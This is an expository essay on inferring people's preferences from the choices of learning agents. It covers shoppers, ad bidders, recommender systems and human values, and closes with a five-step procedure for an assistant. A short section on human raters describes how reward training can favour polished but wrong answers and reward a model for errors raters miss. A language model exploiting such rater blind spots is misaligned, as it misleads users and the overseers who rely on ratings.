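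The observer estimates the rewards from how often the learner has chosen each action so far:

Rₜ(a) = (1/λ) × [ln pₜ(a) − average of ln pₜ over all n actions] + c/n

Here pₜ(a) is action a's share of past choices. The observer has to fix the constant c, the sum of all the rewards, because adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the agent's choices. With two brands, the estimated advantage of B is the log odds divided by λ, as in an ordinary logit model.

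The observer therefore treats early and late choices alike. Suppose a shopper makes 100 purchases while expecting B to be worth 0.5, then learns it is worth 2. The table shows the observer's average estimate when the true advantage of B is 1.

| Uninformed purchases | Informed purchases | B's overall share | Estimated advantage of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 38% | −0.50 |
| 100 | 100 | 55% | 0.22 |
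| 100 | 900 | 70% | 0.83 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 73% | 0.98 |

The estimate improves only because informed purchases eventually far outnumber the uninformed ones. Discarding the first half of the record would remove the early mistakes sooner but make the estimate noisier. The structural models in earlier sections instead use the early purchases to estimate what the shopper expected and how quickly they learned, but the analyst has to assume an updating rule to do this.

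Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the error in every estimated reward at every step t, once the learner has tried all the actions, is at most

(2/λκ) × √[2 ln(2n(T − 1)/ε) / (t − 1)] + (1/κ) × f(t − 1)/(t − 1)

The first term allows for luck in the learner's choices, and the second for the learner's mistakes. Let κ be the probability of the least likely action, either in the record so far or under the true rewards, whichever is smaller. Both terms shrink towards zero as long as κ does not shrink towards zero too.

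For the last row of the table, with ε = 0.05, the two terms are 0.39 and 0.06. The guarantee therefore allows each reward to be wrong by up to 0.44, although the actual error would usually be nearer 0.01. Whether anyone can prove a tighter bound is an open question.

Because of κ, the guarantee is weakest for people who choose well. If λ were 10, an informed shopper would buy A about once in 22,000 purchases, and the observer would wait a very long time to learn anything about A. As λ grows, the shopper becomes more like the one in the counterexample who always buys B. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add that the result may be of little use when there are very many actions, since it doesn't cover the period before the learner has tried them all.

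When there are several states, the same calculation in each state gives the long-run values of the actions, not their rewards. The observer also has to know the sum of those values in each state. Assuming this sum only sets the zero point when there is a single state, but with several states the assumption serves a purpose similar to that of an anchor action, and a wrong one would distort any rewards the observer calculated from the values.

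Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that an observer could also predict the learner's eventual choice probabilities efficiently. They measure the prediction error by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. They expect some method to keep the total divergence over T steps on the order of λ√(nT) with one state, and on the order of λ√T times a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions with several. The proven bound already implies a weaker guarantee, because an observer who knows the rewards approximately can predict the choices approximately. Unlike the proven bound, the conjectured bounds don't contain κ, so actions that the learner rarely takes would not weaken them.

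All the positive results for softmax learners require the learner's estimates to converge on the truth. The estimates of the forgetful household described earlier never do, so the observer's estimate of B's advantage would settle at 0.57. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave learners with such limitations to future work.

### Bidders in advertising auctions

An analyst can infer more from low regret when they know what the agent's other actions would have led to. *Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) studies advertisers bidding for places beside Microsoft's search results, to infer v, the value of a click to each advertiser. Economists usually do this by assuming a Nash equilibrium, in which every bidder is already responding as well as possible to the others. The paper assumes only that bidders learn well enough to have low regret.

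Suppose an advertiser's bids brought in 100 clicks for $100. The analyst calculates from the auction records that a higher fixed bid would have brought 150 clicks for $200, and a lower one 60 clicks for $40. If the advertiser has no regret, the 50 extra clicks were not worth another $100, so v is at most $2. The 40 clicks that the lower bid would have lost must have been worth the $60 it would have saved, so v is at least $1.50. In general, each alternative bid gives an inequality:

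v × extra clicks ≤ extra cost + allowed regret

If the analyst allows for regret of up to $10, the range widens to between $1.25 and $2.20.

The counterexample of Abdel Sadek and colleagues doesn't apply here because the analyst knows everything about the alternatives except v. Varying prices could similarly bound how much more a shopper values detergent B than detergent A. If a no-regret shopper settles on B when it costs 0.8 more than A, but on A when B costs 1.2 more, then the difference in value is between 0.8 and 1.2.

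*An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) also describes a method that narrows the range to a single number by picking, for each bidder, the value at which that bidder's regret would be lowest. On a scale from 1 to 60, the method gave a unique answer for 119 of 120 bidders. For the other, every value from 49 to 52 fitted equally well. A unique answer can still be wrong, because a bidder who learned slowly may have had more regret at the true value than at another.

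According to *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (2019), most work on predicting bids ignores that bidders are learning about an uncertain environment. Noti and Syrgkanis (2020), in *Bid Prediction in Repeated Auctions with Learning*, tested whether this matters, using data from BingAds auctions. Models of no-regret learners predicted bids better than structural models in which bidders always respond optimally to the competition. The predictions improved further when the models let bidders value the visibility of their ads. If advertisers pay for visibility, an analyst who assumes they want only clicks will overestimate what a click is worth to them, even with the right model of how they learn.

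## Applying the econometric lessons to human values

Learning models assume that a shopper's opinion of a brand changes while the brand's true value to them stays the same. That assumption is reasonable for most detergents, but less obviously true of what people usually mean by values, such as which work is worth doing or what they owe to others.

### Finding out and changing

Suppose a shopper's chance of buying brand B rises from 38% to 68% over ten boxes. The shopper may have learned that B removes more stains than they expected (*attribute learning*). They may have known that B smells of lavender, but found out only by using it how much they enjoy the smell (*taste discovery*). Or B may really have been worth only 0.5 to them at first, and they grew to like it (*taste change*).

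Ching and colleagues point out that attribute learning and taste discovery are equivalent if utility is linear in attributes and in the weights people put on them. Let B's value be a weight times the amount of an attribute. One shopper knows that their weight on cleaning power is 1, but expects B to have 0.5 units of cleaning power when it has 2. Another knows that B has 2 units of scent, but expects to put a weight of 0.25 on scent when their true weight is 1. Both expect B to be worth 0.5 and gradually learn that it is worth 2. If they start out equally unsure of B's value and each box they use gives an equally noisy signal of it, the same model describes the purchases of both.

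The equivalence fails for Erdem and Keane's quadratic utility. With that utility, a cautious shopper avoids B if they are unsure of its quality, but not if they are unsure only of the weight w, because utility is linear in w. What consumers learn about their tastes from one product also tends to change what they expect of others. Ching and colleagues describe a 2012 model by Dickstein in which doctors are unsure how much their patients care about each attribute of a drug, so after a bad result with one drug, a doctor may avoid others with the same attributes. A model of attribute learning can reproduce this only if beliefs about different products are correlated.

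Some psychologists doubt that there is always a taste to discover. Work on *constructed preferences*, associated with Paul Slovic, suggests that people often form a preference only when someone asks for one, so the preference depends on how they are asked. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods.

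But unstable valuations don't prove that someone has no stable tastes. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it*, model a consumer who learns about their own fixed tastes from bundles of products that a provider sells. Suppose a shop sells B only with a fabric softener. The shopper expects B to be worth 0.5 to them and the softener 2.5, but B is actually worth 2 and the softener 1. Each bundle is worth the 3 they expected, so on average they learn nothing.

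If the shopper instead expects 1.5 from the softener, each bundle turns out 1 better than expected. A shopper who is equally unsure about both products will eventually credit half of this to each, and so value the softener at 2, further from the truth than before. Their apparent preferences then depend on which products they happened to try together. This could explain some of the inconsistency that psychologists observe, but hardly the effect of social security numbers, which contain no information about the goods.

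Taste change is a more serious problem, because early and late purchases no longer reflect the same tastes. Suppose B's value to the shopper really rises from 0.5 to 1.75 over ten boxes. An analyst who assumes learning will conclude that B was worth 2 all along and that the shopper bought A early on partly out of ignorance, even though the shopper was right about B's value at the time.

Other data can help to distinguish the three cases. If newcomers lack facts about B, a full and accurate description should raise its share from 38% to 73%, and two randomly chosen groups of about thirty people each would usually be enough to detect the increase. The description would not help someone who already knows the facts. To separate taste discovery from taste change, the analyst could ask people how much they enjoy each box as they use it. Someone discovering a taste enjoys the first box as much as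 the tenth, on average, while their expectations adjust to match. Someone whose taste is changing enjoys the later boxes more.

If a shopper's tastes change, even a perfect record of their enjoyment wouldn't show which taste should count. An analyst can sometimes avoid the question by treating "B after ten boxes" as a different product from "a first box of B", and asking which sequence of boxes the shopper prefers. That works for an acquired taste in coffee, but less well for a religious conversion, because the person before and the person after may disagree about which life is better.

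### Detergent, careers and moral commitments

Applying the econometric method to values requires four premises: there is a stable target to estimate, experience reveals it, choices respond to beliefs in a known way, and the analyst sees what people do after learning. The table shows whether each premise holds for three kinds of choice.

| Premise | Detergent | Career | Moral commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
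| Stable target | Households want clean clothes for years | Needs change with age, and a job can change the person | The person may still be deciding what to value |
| Experience reveals it | Every wash is a signal | Each job takes months to judge, and a bad manager can spoil a good career | Keeping a commitment shows what it costs, but may not show whether it is right |
| Known response to beliefs | A logit model is a fair start | Employers, family and money restrict the choice | People break commitments they still believe in, and keep others for show |
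| Choices after learning | A panel may record dozens | Most people try few careers | There may be no point at which learning ends |

The last premise fails most clearly for careers. In the running example, nearly all the shoppers soon try B. But suppose people with the same beliefs and λ as the shoppers choose a career only three times in their lives and don't look ahead. About 24% would never try the better career. Since careers matter more than detergent, the believed gap in value might be 1.5 instead of 0.5, and then 55% would never try it.

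Some apparent changes in values are changes in beliefs about how to get something else. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) gives the example of Miriam, who values being vaccinated because she values being free of flu. A utility function can record that she values both, but not that she values one because of the other. If Miriam learned that the vaccine didn't work, she would presumably stop wanting it, and an analyst who had recorded only that she liked being vaccinated would think her values had changed. An analyst could make the same mistake about someone who leaves a well-paid job after the pay falls. Stable values are therefore easier to find among the things people want for their own sake.

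Every premise of the consumer-learning models is harder to defend for moral commitments. If someone gives up meat for a year and then goes back to it, their purchases don't show whether they learned how much they missed it, changed their mind about animals, or lacked willpower.

The usual proofs that information is valuable also assume that people's values are settled. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends decision theory to people who are unsure of their own values, and proves that under broad conditions refining them before acting is worthwhile. This gives an analyst some reason to trust considered commitments more than hasty ones, much as they trust experienced buyers more than newcomers. But an analyst who sees only behaviour may be unable to tell whether someone has thought harder about their values or given in to their friends.

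### Modelling mistakes and temptation

Some machine-learning researchers have tried to infer people's mistakes along with their preferences. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) consider someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A model that treats departures from the best choice as random noise may predict the smoking well and still be wrong about what this person values.

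Their agents can have false beliefs and can be inconsistent over time. An inconsistent agent divides the value of a reward d days away by 1 + kd. With k = 1, it prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which it values at only $55. But it prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because it values them at $3.44 and $3.23. A *naive* agent doesn't foresee that it will prefer the $100 when the 30th day comes, and a *sophisticated* agent does.

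The agents walk around a small simulated town looking for somewhere to eat. One sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a donut shop and goes in. If this agent is naive, it must value the café more than the donuts, but not by enough to resist them. A sophisticated agent with similar preferences takes a longer route to avoid the donut shop. But an agent might also take the longer route because it wants noodles from a shop there and doesn't know the shop is closed. The program gives each of these explanations a probability.

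In one example, the agent eats donuts twice and at the café once, yet the program assigns a 59% probability to the agent preferring the café. A model that doesn't allow for inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and treats the café visit as noise. The 59% depends on the program's prior assumptions, and rises if they make large random errors less likely.

Evans and colleagues checked these inferences against people's judgements. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought the agent preferred the café, with a 95% interval of 47% to 61%. That is close to the program's answer, but also consistent with an even split. In another experiment, 120 people rated explanations based on temptation highest. These results show that the program interprets behaviour roughly as people do, but not that either interpretation is correct, because nobody knows what a simulated diner really wants.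 Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority.

### Can behaviour separate values from irrationality?

Evans and colleagues could infer preferences and mistakes together because they allowed only a few kinds of mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens without such limits. They model a person as a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns rewards into behaviour and captures all the person's rationality and irrationality. Even an observer who knows the person's behaviour perfectly sees only the planner's output, p(R).

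For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. If a shopper always buys B, for example, at least three explanations fit:

- The shopper prefers B and chooses what they prefer.
- The shopper prefers A and always chooses what they like less.
- The shopper has no preference and buys B regardless.

The logit model has the same problem. An informed shopper buys B 73% of the time, so the log odds of buying B are about 1, and the model sets them equal to λ times B's advantage. This means B is better by about 1 if λ is 1, but worse by about 1 if λ is −1. Setting λ = 1 chooses the units and also assumes that people tend to choose what they like.

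An analyst can resolve the ambiguity caused by reward shaping by watching people in different environments, but this won't reveal whether a shopper is choosing the option they prefer or the one they like less. A shopper who always chooses the worse option could do so in every environment. An assistant that acted on the wrong explanation could do great harm by trying to give the shopper what they like least.

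When explanations fit equally well, scientists often pick the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't help either. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding two minus signs, one to the planner and one to the reward, turns a sensible explanation into its opposite, so the two are about equally simple. An explanation in which the person has no preferences and just follows a fixed rule is also close to the simplest possible, because every explanation has to reproduce the behaviour. They conjecture that a sensible explanation is more complex, because it must specify the person's biases in detail, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people pay for chocolate more than what they pay for wine.

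The argument about minus signs is hard to refute, but the conjecture is less certain. A sensible explanation of human behaviour is complicated, but the behaviour itself is complicated too. The shortest program that reproduces it might work by pursuing goals imperfectly, in which case the sensible explanation would be about as simple as any other. Simplicity would then no longer count against the sensible explanation, but it still wouldn't distinguish that explanation from its opposite.

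Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions*, such as which rewards are plausible and what counts as a mistake. People often agree about what others want, so they must already share some of these assumptions. But the assumptions also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways.

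This conclusion would not surprise an econometrician. Ching and colleagues quote a 1950 article by Koopmans, Rubin and Leipnik, who argued that passive observation can never distinguish between mathematically equivalent descriptions of the same data. Economists responded by stating their assumptions and estimating preferences anyway. Assumptions about values differ in that prediction may not be enough to test them, as the essay *preferences as an instinctive stance* explains. Philosophers such as Daniel Dennett attribute beliefs and desires to people to predict what they will do, so a wrong attribution can show up as a failed prediction. If the aim is instead to give people what they want, two attributions may predict equally well but recommend opposite actions.

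Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how well rewards can be inferred from modest assumptions. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. This doesn't exclude the reversed explanation, so they also assumed either that the person is close to rational or that the observer already knows the reward in some of the tasks. They then trained a neural network to model how simulated people planned and used it to infer the unknown rewards.

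Learning the biases sometimes gave better results than assuming the wrong ones. But replacing an exact calculation of the best plan with a neural network introduced errors that worsened the results by much more than learning the biases improved them. Better networks might reduce these errors. The assumption that people plan the same way across tasks may be harder to improve on, since someone may be careful with money and impulsive about food.

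Known biases can even help reveal preferences. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example where a rational person avoids a dangerous hole whatever the rewards nearby, so their route doesn't show which reward they prefer. An over-optimistic person risks the hole to reach the larger reward. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) goes further and claims that anyone who knows both a person's behaviour and their irrationality can deduce their preferences. That holds only if the preferences affect the behaviour. For example, knowing that a shopper always copies a neighbour doesn't reveal what the shopper likes.

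### Recommenders that shape what people learn

The observer so far has only watched people choose, but a recommender system, such as one that suggests films, also influences what people try and therefore what they learn. It may also misread exploration. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of a viewer who samples many genres before settling on thrillers. A system that took the early choices at face value might conclude that this viewer loves variety.

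*Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes how such errors can reinforce themselves. If a system slightly favours one kind of film, users learn mostly about that kind, their choices reflect this, and the system recommends still more of it. Recommending the best film may not correct the problem, because a user who underrates the film will turn it down and never learn how good it is.

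In Yao and colleagues' model, the system offers two items at a time and observes only which one the user picks. Users judge an item more accurately if they have tried similar ones, and may lean towards or away from unfamiliar items. A number γ, between 0 and ½, measures how slowly users learn or how strongly unfamiliarity sways them. The researchers designed an algorithm whose total regret grows roughly like T^(½ + γ) over T rounds. For 10,000 rounds, T^(½ + γ) is 100 if γ is 0, 1,000 if it is 0.25 and 10,000 if it is ½. At ½, the average regret per round never shrinks, because users may never learn what they like. The researchers tested the algorithm only on artificial data.

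Systems often get even less information than a choice between two items. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (2021) studies a system that observes only whether users accept or reject what it offers, and finds that it inevitably does worse than one that observes how good each item turned out to be.

Trust in the system can also stop it from learning. In *Deviation-Based Learning* (2021), users have information that the recommender lacks, and the recommender learns from them when they ignore its advice. Once its advice is fairly good, users follow it blindly and it learns almost nothing more. The loss each time is small, but the total keeps growing. If the recommender instead makes no recommendation when the options look about equally good, users fall back on their own knowledge, and the total loss stays below a fixed limit however many users there are.

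These models assume that the system is designed to find what suits the user. Della Lena and colleagues consider providers who may prefer that users don't learn what suits them. They show that a provider can slow this learning without knowing anyone's tastes, by repeatedly offering bundles of products that are already popular and often consumed together. Offering unusual combinations speeds it up. The result is theoretical, but it suggests that a firm's sales records may be least informative about tastes when the firm profits from customers' mistakes.

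### Raters who can't check the answers

Companies that train language models often ask people which of two answers is better. They then fit a reward function to these comparisons, usually with a logit formula, and train the model to score well on it. A rater who can't check an answer is like a shopper choosing between two products without having tried one of them.

Suppose one answer is plain and correct, and another is polished but contains an error that makes it worthless. If raters don't notice the error and tend to prefer the polished answer, the fitted reward will rank that answer higher, and more ratings of the same kind won't help. Shoppers who try B eventually correct their mistake, but a rater may never hear what happened to someone who relied on the answer. Training can make the problem worse by rewarding the model for errors that raters miss.

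Raters are also learning about the task itself. Giles and Chan note that people who label images or rank demonstrations may not understand their instructions precisely until they have worked through some examples. A company could therefore give later ratings more weight, but raters may become careless as they tire. Specialists could check a random sample of early and late ratings to see which problem is bigger.

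### A procedure

Suppose an assistant is trying to work out whether an accountant would be happier as a teacher. The econometric experience suggests five steps.

1. Record experience as well as choices. The assistant should note whether the accountant has ever taught, how much they enjoyed it at the time, which other options they had, and whether its own suggestions influenced them.
2. Give informed choices more weight. Whether the accountant kept up volunteer tutoring after a year reveals more than which degree they chose at eighteen. But people with long experience of teaching are mostly those who liked it, so the assistant has to correct for this before generalising from them to anyone else.
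3. Ask about beliefs, especially ones that someone can check. If the accountant expects teachers to earn half of what they do, reluctance to teach may not reflect their values. The assistant should also ask how sure they are.
4. Vary the information. A week in a classroom, offered to a random half of a group of interested accountants, would show how much of their reluctance comes from not knowing the work. For moral questions, it is harder to provide information without also applying pressure, so the assistant should present the best arguments on several sides.
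5. Report all the values that fit. The assistant should repeat the analysis with different learning rules, different assumptions about mistakes, and the possibility that tastes have changed.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call the rewards that fit the evidence the *feasible set*, and propose acting to do as well as possible under the least favourable of them. The best action then depends on how the assistant measures success. Suppose accounting is worth 1 a year to the accountant, and teaching could be worth either 0.5 or 2, given the evidence. If the assistant measures success by the value of the chosen job, accounting is better, because it is worth 1 and teaching could be worth only 0.5. If it measures success by the loss compared with the better job, teaching is better, because the accountant could lose 1 a year by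 staying but only 0.5 by switching. If the accountant can teach for a year and then return, a trial is better than either permanent choice. The accountant would lose at most 0.5, and may learn that teaching is worth 1 more than accounting in every later year.
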